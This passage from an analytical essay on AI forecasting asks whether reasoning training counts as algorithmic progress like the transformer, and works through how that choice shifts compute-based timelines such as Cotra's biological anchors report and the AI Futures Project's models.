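The tenfold gain accounts for only a fifth of the progress but more than half of the uncertainty. Forecasters can reasonably include rare breakthroughs in a long-run average, but they should then widen the range of their forecasts, especially forecasts that cover only a few years. Byrnes doubts that Amodei's small and medium gains add up to so much. If Byrnes is right, the large gains matter even more.

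### Do longer records help?

Language models offer so few cases that it makes sense to look at other fields. Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) covers Boolean satisfiability (a standard problem in logic), board games, factoring, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. Improvements tended to be incremental, and progress looked fairly smooth over periods of years.

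Grace's findings support the idea that algorithmic progress can be steady across many inventions. They are weaker evidence of how often an advance like the transformer occurs. She warns that the data are often noisy, and the previous sections showed that a noisy series can hide a tenfold jump. Her study also came out just as deep learning was taking over machine learning, so it covers almost none of the period in question.

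AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped found, later investigated discontinuous progress in the history of technology. It found ten abrupt jumps that each delivered more than a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and 53 smaller or less clear-cut ones. So large jumps do happen, and a smooth trend doesn't rule them out. But AI Impacts chose some cases because they looked likely to contain jumps, so the count isn't a fair estimate of how often jumps occur in a typical field.

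It's also unclear whether the transformer would qualify. AI Impacts looked for jumps equal to at least ten years of progress. If required compute halves every eight months, a tenfold gain equals a little over two years. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer's gain at 2017 budgets was 77-fold, and that everything else halved required compute only every 41 months. The transformer would then equal about 21 years of other progress. Until researchers agree on the size of the transformer's gain, they can't say which historical events to compare it with.

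The NanoGPT speedrun offers a much shorter history of progress. In this contest, which began in May 2024, entrants try to train a small version of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports that progress was very uneven in calendar time. A test for structural breaks found the clearest break at the twelfth record, when entrants switched to a faster implementation of attention, and later records brought smaller improvements on average. The commenter relied on a summary by Google's Gemini, and the contest rewards speed on particular chips instead of fewer operations, so this is only a hint that frequent small improvements don't guarantee a constant rate.

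### Two exchanges about reasoning training

Aaron Scher estimated for MIRI that catch-up progress is 16- to 60-fold a year. Under his post, Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, argues that this overstates it, partly because later models are more likely to have had reasoning training. Scher and Shah also discussed the comparison with the transformer directly.

Scher asks why that is a problem. He says someone could make the same complaint about an older analysis in which later models were more likely to be transformers, and he would answer "that's algorithmic progress for ya". He dates this hypothetical analysis to 2008–2015, which must be a slip, since the transformer didn't exist yet. But he also suggests that reasoning models may be different because they may substitute inference compute for training compute, which could make it improper to compare them with models that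 use little inference compute.

Shah replies that this is his objection. In his view, the point of measuring catch-up progress is to find out what developers pay for a given benefit. Training compute used to be a good proxy for that cost, but with reasoning models it no longer is. He accepts that running a model on today's tasks costs little in absolute terms, so if those tasks were catastrophically dangerous, the extra inference compute would hardly matter. But he doesn't think models are close to that point, and he thinks the cost does matter for the most advanced economically useful tasks.

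Scher and Shah made similar short-term predictions despite disagreeing about how much of the progress was algorithmic. In September 2025, a DeepSeek model trained with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP scored about 66 on the capability index that Scher used. Shah predicted that a year later, the least training compute needed to reach 65 would be about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, with an 80% interval from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24. Scher also considered this 13-fold fall quite likely, but Shah expected this measure to overstate what he would call catch-up progress.

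The other exchange is about whether reasoning training can be measured as an efficiency gain at all. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes groups it with training on human feedback, tools, and the ability to handle images and sound, as changes that are "not really quantifiable as 'efficiency'". A commenter disagrees, arguing that a much smaller model with post-training can match a larger one without it, so the improvement can be stated as a saving in compute. The commenter is particularly impressed by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check.

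Byrnes answers that he is asking only whether these methods explain the published claims of exponential progress, and he thinks they don't. The eight-month estimate uses perplexity, and Amodei's remarks about efficiency gains don't seem to refer to reinforcement learning. The commenter agrees that Amodei discusses reinforcement learning separately, under the heading "shifting the paradigm", but still considers reinforcement learning algorithmic progress. The commenter also says that perplexity is no longer a suitable measure, because only pre-training reduces it. Analysts should compare benchmark scores with both training and inference compute.

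The commenter is right that researchers can express the gain from reasoning as a multiple of training compute, as Ho and Berg do with their tenfold estimate. But researchers measured the trend without that gain, and stating it in the same unit doesn't make it part of the trend.

The commenter adds that reinforcement learning made new kinds of training data useful, such as collections of problems with checkable answers, which would have had little value before. There may be no good way to divide the credit between the method and the data. The same is true of the transformer, which made it worthwhile to train on far more text.

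### How alike are the two advances?

| | Transformer | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| Inference cost | A model predicts the same number of tokens as an LSTM would | A model often writes tens of times as many tokens per question |
| Breadth | Improved nearly all work on language, and later spread to images | Improved most benchmarks tested, but mainly helps where answers are easy to check |
| Change with training compute | The gain over an LSTM appears to grow as compute increases | Not yet measured at the frontier |

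Reasoning models differ most clearly from the transformer in inference cost. A forecaster who counts the whole tenfold gain as algorithmic progress has to track inference costs separately.

Defenders of counting reasoning models in the trend can make two fair points. Newer reasoning models need less inference compute, since they reach the same scores with far fewer tokens. The transformer also changed how developers used compute, because it made very large training runs practical. These points support adjusting the measure to include inference compute rather than leaving the forecast as it is.

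Reasoning training and the transformer are more alike in breadth. The gains from reasoning training are uneven, but it has had less time to spread, and the transformer's gains were also uneven at first. The early evidence for the transformer came from translation, and researchers needed three more years to produce a competitive vision transformer.

How the gain from reasoning changes with compute matters most for a long forecast, but it is also what we have the least evidence about. If the gain stays near tenfold, it is a one-time jump, but if larger models benefit more, it could keep raising measured progress for years, as the transformer seems to have done. The experiment by Boizard and colleagues provides weak evidence that the gain grows somewhat with scale, but only in models far smaller than frontier models.

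The two advances also came at different stages of the growth in compute. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* attributes much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 to a millionfold increase in pre-training. Growth in pre-training then slowed markedly, and developers turned to reinforcement learning. The transformer came before the long period of growth and helped make it worthwhile. Reasoning training came after the slowdown, so some of its gain may have replaced progress that forecasters expected from larger pre-training runs. Adding that gain to a forecast that still assumes the old rate of growth in pre-training could therefore count some progress twice.

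### Can a smooth trend cover a change of method?

Forecasters argued over a version of this problem before reasoning models existed. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford to train "transformative" AI, using the human brain to estimate the compute required. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. The report assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years.

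Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) attacks that assumption in an imaginary dialogue with Open Philanthropy. Yudkowsky expects developers to use "an algorithmically different approach that eats computing power in a different way", instead of a faster version of the current one. His imaginary opponent asks whether the halving time already covers this. He answers by applying the assumption to the past, where he thinks it implies that:

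- a developer using only methods from before the transformer could match GPT-2 with about twice GPT-2's compute;
- a program using 2006 methods could play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute;
- pre-deep-learning methods could reproduce any deep-learning result of 2021 with about 50 times the compute.

He clearly thinks these are absurd. Later evidence supports him on the language example, since Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 77-fold gain over the LSTM at 2017 budgets. But part of the problem is the slow rate he was criticising. A halving time of eight months implies a factor of 8 over the two years before GPT-2, and nearly 6 million over the fifteen years from 2006 to 2021.

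A faster rate doesn't address his other point, that some older methods couldn't make good use of extra compute at all. He writes that in 2006, making neural networks wider helped little and making them deeper didn't work. The winning 2007 entry in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, combined 107 models because researchers had no standard way to turn much more compute into a better single model. If an old method stops improving as compute grows, no finite amount of compute lets it match the new one, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined.

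The same problem could arise with reasoning models. The commenter who wanted to express reinforcement learning as efficiency also said it made possible some tasks that were far out of reach for GPT-3 and GPT-4. A halving time can include that gain only if ordinary models could eventually do those tasks with more pre-training, which would make the gain large but finite. The gain is probably finite for the science and mathematics benchmarks that Ho and Berg used, but nobody has shown this for long autonomous tasks.

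Scott Alexander gives the opposing view in Astral Codex Ten. In principle, a program could play Go by searching every possible game, although that would take far more compute than exists. He therefore counts a better method as "just algorithmic progress", which Cotra's model includes, because it reduces the compute needed for a task that was already possible. This works as a definition, but it doesn't show that new methods will arrive at the rate she assumed.

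Cotra seems to have treated breakthroughs and incremental progress separately. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, she discusses breakthroughs that make a task feasible, then names Hernandez and Brown's image study as her main source "for incremental progress". In the debate that followed Yudkowsky's essay, one commenter thought that halving every 2.5 years was about right for ordinary progress, but that the rate should be faster if it included the really important ideas that come about once a decade.

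In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then a leader of Open Philanthropy, defends the report differently. He says the report estimates when one very expensive route to transformative AI will become affordable, and doesn't assume that deep learning will produce transformative AI. By then, somebody may have used that route or found a cheaper one, so the estimate is a soft upper limit on how long transformative AI will take. He also thinks it would be a mistake to be confident that a new paradigm will dominate by 2040, because deep learning had already led the field for nearly a decade.

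Karnofsky doesn't discuss the GPT-2 and Go examples. His defence assumes only that the existing route will keep working, so that new methods can bring the date forward but not push it back. It doesn't depend on a smooth trend that predicts breakthroughs. For reasoning models, this supports treating the old trend as a cautious baseline, but not the claim that the trend already included them.

Yudkowsky suspected that GPT models would stop improving with scale not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at about the level GPT-4 would reach. Non-reasoning models kept improving after GPT-4, although newer data and methods contributed as well as scale. Karnofsky has also been right so far that deep learning would remain dominant, since reasoning models are still neural networks trained by gradient descent.

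Yudkowsky's warning about hindsight has held up better. He predicted that somebody in 2040 would claim everything had happened on trend, but that nobody could know beforehand which trend that person would choose. Reasoning models already fit this description, since an analyst can call them a continuation of algorithmic progress or a break in the growth of capabilities, depending on which series the analyst extends. A forecast made in 2023 would have been a real test only if the forecaster had specified which series mattered and how large a gain to expect.

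### From the same kind to the same rate

Even if reasoning training counts as algorithmic progress, the pace of that progress could have changed. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) counts better reinforcement learning and reasoning models as algorithmic progress, and describes that progress as faster than before.

Whether reasoning models arrived "on trend" depends on how large a breakthrough the trend allowed for. On the 2024 study's figures, the trend includes one 9.6-fold gain in nine years. Spread evenly, that is a gain of about 6-fold over the seven and a quarter years between the transformer and o1, so a tenfold gain from reasoning would be somewhat larger than the trend allowed for. On the figures from Gundlach and colleagues, the trend includes a 352-fold gain in eleven years, or about 48-fold over the same interval. A tenfold gain would then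 be much too small, and the trend would need other large advances to continue.

These comparisons are rough because the two gains come from different measures. They also show that a forecaster who counts reasoning models as the breakthrough expected from the trend can't then use the same trend to predict another one in the next few years.

Future progress also depends on whether reasoning training brings a one-time gain. In the exchange with Byrnes, the commenter argues that model distillation (training a small model on a larger one's output) brings a large gain when developers first adopt it, but that the gap between distilled and ordinary models then stays about the same unless the technique improves. Reasoning training could follow this pattern, with a large gain in 2024 and ordinary progress afterwards. Or developers could keep finding better training problems and methods, and the gain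 would keep growing.

Redwood Research's *Trust me bro just one more RL scale* considers one version of the second possibility. Some people expect a sudden jump once companies obtain much better practice environments for reinforcement learning. Redwood Research is sceptical because ongoing improvements to those environments are "already priced into the existing trend". That argument is reasonable for a trend in recent models, because developers trained them while the environments were improving.

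The transformer precedent doesn't carry over to the eight-month estimate, which contains no reasoning models. A forecaster who starts from progress since late 2024 shouldn't add a separate gain for reasoning models, because the data already include it. One who starts from the eight-month estimate can't use the precedent to justify leaving that gain out, and needs to state how much of it to add and how much inference compute it requires.

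## How much does the answer change a compute-based forecast?

How a forecaster treats reasoning models moves the forecast date by about a year and a half for a milestone that needs a thousand times today's effective compute, in an example worked out later in this section. For a milestone that needs a million times today's effective compute, the date moves by nearly three years. The choice matters most in long forecasts. The best-known of these, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors report, was wrong mainly about algorithmic progress.

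### Where Cotra's halving time came from

A forecast like Cotra's compares the training compute that developers can afford, which rises, with the compute that the milestone requires, which falls as algorithms improve. If R is the requirement with 2020 methods and h is the halving time in years, the requirement in year t is

R × 2^(−(t − 2020)/h)

The forecast date is the year in which affordable compute reaches this number. Cotra took R from a weighted set of guesses, several of them based on the human brain, and set h at two to three years.

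That is slower than nearly all the evidence Cotra cites in the passage on algorithms that Astral Codex Ten reprints. Her main source was the 16-month halving time that Hernandez and Brown found for image models. They also reported that the time commercial software needed to solve a standard set of optimization problems on fixed hardware halved about every 13 months from 1996 to 2017. For Katja Grace's study of six fields, Cotra relied on another researcher's summary, which put the halving time at 13 to 36 months.

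Cotra lengthened the halving time for two reasons. First, the studies measured narrow tasks with clear scores, which many researchers could work on directly. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train one, and any reductions would have to carry over from other tasks. Second, a transformative model might need progress on several partly separate problems, such as vision, language and motor control. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any of the other three main inputs, and that she expected many readers to change it.

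The first reason still partly applies. In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho writes that benchmark-based estimates probably overstate progress on real work, though not by much.

Cotra's rate did not include gains from the transformer, because the 16-month figure came from convolutional networks. Language models had already been using transformers for three years, so she was more likely to have left out a breakthrough than to have counted one twice.

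### What the slow rate cost

In a 2026 retrospective in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander finds that most of Cotra's premises held up but that her forecast was about twenty years too late. He uses John Crox's comparison of Epoch AI's data with the inputs to Cotra's model and to a successor by Tom Davidson. Cotra had algorithms improving by 30% a year, a halving time of about 32 months, whereas Epoch AI's figure was 200%, or threefold. Including growth in physical compute, effective compute was expected to grow 3.6-fold a year but grew 10.7-fold. Alexander thinks that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close to current ones. Ho, citing Alexander, writes that Cotra's timeline may have been "over a decade too long" for this reason.

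A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Alexander describes the distance in Cotra's model as about twelve orders of magnitude. Dividing 3.6 by 1.3 leaves growth of about 2.8-fold a year for physical compute, and the rates can then be changed one at a time:

| Assumption | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to cover twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates | 3.6 times | 21.6 |
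| Image-model halving time of 16 months, not lengthened | 4.7 times | 18.0 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year | 8.3 times | 13.0 |
| Physical compute corrected as well | 10.7 times | 11.7 |

(Cotra used a spread of requirements instead of a single distance, so the differences between rows mean more than the totals.)

Correcting algorithmic progress brings the forecast forward by 8.5 years, while correcting physical compute brings it forward by little more than one. Cotra's decision to lengthen the halving time accounts for 3.6 of the 8.5 years. The other five or so come from using a rate for image models when language models were improving faster, so her forecast would have been about five years too late even without that adjustment. The size of the shift also depends on how fast the other inputs grow. If physical compute only doubled each year, the same correction would bring the forecast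 forward by more than 13 years, so "over a decade" is a fair description in that case.

Alexander attributes the slow rate of algorithmic progress in image classification to AlexNet's score being an easy target, but Erdil and Besiroglu's results suggest that this is only part of the explanation.

A more serious problem with his comparison is that he treats threefold a year as the actual rate, when it is the 2024 study's estimate, for which Epoch AI now gives an interval from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. With Epoch AI's figure for physical compute, twelve orders of magnitude would take 16 years at 1.5-fold progress a year and under eight at the tenfold rate that Ho now considers most likely. Cotra's rate was very probably too low, but nobody knows by how much.

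The threefold estimate also doesn't include reasoning models. Alexander discusses them separately, as a "kink" in METR's time horizons around 2024, and thinks the kink was too small to matter on a scale of many orders of magnitude. He is right if the gain was a single tenfold jump, which would cover one of the twelve orders of magnitude and, at 10.7-fold a year, shorten the forecast by just under a year. But if reasoning training raised the rate of algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year, the twelve orders of magnitude would take 7.7 years instead of 11.7.

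Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, whom Alexander quotes, was among the early critics of Cotra's model. He thought it was overconfident because it used single fixed values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency instead of distributions that change over time. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model comes closer to this. It starts from the image-model rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year (a halving time of nine months), with an 80% interval from 0.244 to 0.775. It then multiplies that rate by a separate factor for how well progress on images carries over to transformative models. The distribution for this factor is based on an internal poll. The factor is still guesswork, but readers can see it and change it.

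### Four ways to count reasoning models

Suppose a forecaster in 2024, just before the first reasoning models, expects training compute to grow 4.1-fold a year and wants to know when effective compute will have grown by some factor G. The answer is

years = (log G − log J) / (log c + log a)

Here c is the yearly growth in training compute, a is the yearly gain in efficiency, and J is the size of any one-time jump (1 if there is none). With the eight-month halving time, a is 2.83. For a gap of 1,000 and no jump, the formula gives 3/(0.613 + 0.452), or 2.8 years.

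| Treatment of reasoning models | J | a | Gap of 1,000 | Gap of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Already inside the old trend | 1 | 2.83 | 2.8 years | 5.6 years |
| (b) An extra tenfold level shift | 10 | 2.83 | 1.9 years | 4.7 years |
| (c) A lasting rise in the rate | 1 | 10 | 1.9 years | 3.7 years |
| (d) One past jump inflated the old trend, and no new one comes | 1 | 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

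Treatments (b) and (c) give the same answer for the small gap but differ by a year for the large one. A tenfold jump saves 0.94 years at these rates, however far away the milestone is. A faster rate saves a fixed share of the time, here 34%, so it saves more when the milestone is further away. The two savings are equal at a gap of about 875, which is close to the small gap of 1,000. The faster rate gains a factor of 3.5 on the old one each year, so it takes 1.8 years to match the tenfold jump and exceeds it after that.

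A forecaster predicting a nearby milestone therefore doesn't need to know whether reasoning models brought a one-time jump in algorithmic efficiency or a change in how fast it grows. For a distant milestone, this is the most important question to settle, and the efficiency estimates based on recent data can't settle it.

Treatment (b) also depends on how much of the tenfold gain comes from better training and how much from longer thinking. If the two contribute equally, each accounts for a factor of about 3.2, and counting only the training part saves less than six months. A developer gets the rest of the gain only by paying for more inference compute.

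The rate in (d) is a guess about what the trend would have been without the transformer. The 2024 study's figures imply a rate of about 2.2-fold a year, while those of Gundlach and colleagues imply about 1.2-fold. At 1.2-fold, the two gaps would take 4.3 and 8.5 years to close. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, uncertainty about how much of the past trend came from one breakthrough affects the forecast more than anything about reasoning models.

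### Two accounting errors

The first error is to add an allowance for breakthroughs to a rate that already includes one. At 2.83-fold a year, efficiency rises about 11,600-fold in nine years. Suppose that rise includes the transformer's 9.6-fold gain. A forecaster who projects the same rate over the next nine years and then multiplies by ten for "the next transformer" gets 116,000-fold, which assumes two breakthroughs when the record includes only one.

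A forecaster can be consistent either by keeping the full rate and adding nothing, or by removing the old breakthrough and adding a new one explicitly. Removing the transformer leaves a gain of about 1,200-fold over nine years, and a new tenfold gain brings the total back to about 12,000-fold. The second method takes more work, but it requires the forecaster to state how large the next breakthrough is and how likely it is to come in time, assumptions that a smooth rate hides. In the example, the difference between 2.83-fold and 2-fold a year is equivalent to one tenfold breakthrough every six and a half years, which is more frequent than a single transformer between 2012 and 2023 would suggest.

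The same mistake is possible with newer data. Ho's tenfold rate includes post-training, so a forecaster who uses it shouldn't also multiply by ten for reasoning models. If the forecast starts from GPT-5, J should be 1 whatever the forecaster thinks about the trend, because GPT-5's capabilities already include the first gain from reasoning training.

The second error is to apply a pre-training rate to systems whose gains come largely from post-training. The eight-month figure doesn't measure how quickly developers improve at reinforcement learning, and that rate could be faster or slower.

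This error can also affect the compute term. OpenAI used only about three times as much compute to train GPT-5 as GPT-4, which is growth of 1.6-fold a year. Combining that with the old 2.83-fold rate implies that a millionfold gain would take nine years, but the old rate excludes gains from post-training, where developers were putting their effort while OpenAI's training compute grew slowly. Both rates need to cover the same years and the same stages of training. Developers publish little about post-training compute, so forecasters usually can't match the rates this way and should use a wide range for a instead.

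### If growth in compute slows

The formula treats c and a as independent, so if compute stops growing, algorithms carry on as before. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, work out what happens if they are linked. In their model, a system's time horizon depends on effective compute, and researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute:

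dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the efficiency of algorithms and E is the compute spent on experiments. The constant β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve, and λ measures how much additional experiments help. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(−β) × E^λ. This rate stays constant only if it is λ/β times the growth rate of E, and the model settles into this pattern fairly quickly. If experiment compute and training compute both grow half as fast, algorithmic efficiency also grows half as fast.

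In the example, halving the growth of compute on a logarithmic scale reduces it from 4.1-fold to about 2-fold a year. Under treatment (a), closing the millionfold gap then takes 7.9 years instead of 5.6 if algorithmic progress is unaffected, and 11.3 years if it slows in proportion. This difference is larger than the difference between any two of the four treatments.

Whitfill and colleagues apply the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. Systems that complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years, because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period.

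Their evidence supports only the model's link between compute and capability. In the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and a single slope explains about 91% of the variation within the series, though the line flattens somewhat at the top. They assume the link between experiments and algorithms, and they call that assumption contestable. This assumption leaves out human researchers and rules out AI systems speeding up algorithmic research without more compute.

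Scale-dependent innovations would link the two terms in another way, because developers would need larger training runs to get the full benefit. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho suggests that reasoning training depends on scale. It would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, but it became important at the scale of GPT-4. If the next breakthroughs are like that, a slowdown in compute would delay them too, and a forecaster couldn't assume they would arrive at the rate the old trend implies.

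Progress probably doesn't rise in strict proportion to compute. Scores on Epoch AI's index rose faster after 2024 even though OpenAI's training compute grew slowly, and Ho thinks better data may depend less on large training runs. But the compute used for experiments may have kept growing during that time.

### How the AI Futures Project handles it

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, still uses effective compute but no longer estimates the requirement from the brain. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) extrapolates METR's time horizons to the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff. It models software progress as the output of human researchers, AI systems and experiment compute. Adding experiment compute made one of its median forecasts about a year later, and projecting slower growth in compute and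 staff added about another year.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, reports that if time horizons grow exponentially and his other settings stay fixed, the automated coder arrives in 2034. The date moves to 2030 if he uses the doubling time of about four months seen since developers scaled up reinforcement learning.

In December 2025 Kokotajlo leaned towards thinking the faster rate was temporary, because developers couldn't keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly once it made up most of their training compute. He expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average from about then. On that view, reasoning models bring a few years of faster growth that amount to a large level shift, somewhere between (b) and (c). He also asked whether forecasters should include a yearly chance that a new paradigm changes the slope, which would account for breakthroughs explicitly instead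 of averaging them into the trend.

The slowdown hadn't appeared in the public scores by mid-2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

For its August 2026 update, the AI Futures Project calibrated effective compute to Epoch AI's index, using the current top score of 161 and growth rate of 15 points a year. The score therefore includes the first gain from reasoning training, and the growth rate includes whatever reasoning training still contributes. The forecasters avoid both accounting errors because they add no separate allowance and take their rate from recent models. They start from something like treatment (c), although growth in compute, staffing and the automation of research can then change the rate. They write that treating training compute as a single number that determines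 capability seems "increasingly fraught".

The update adds two methods that depend less on training compute, one based on revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. For the programmer method, Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers twice as fast, that the speedup minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a 20-fold speedup. Growing from 1 to 19 takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. The forecasters find it somewhat encouraging that all three methods produce similar dates. But all three start from growth rates measured since reasoning models arrived, so their agreement isn't evidence that those rates will last. If the doubling took ten months instead of five, the same calculation would give early 2030.
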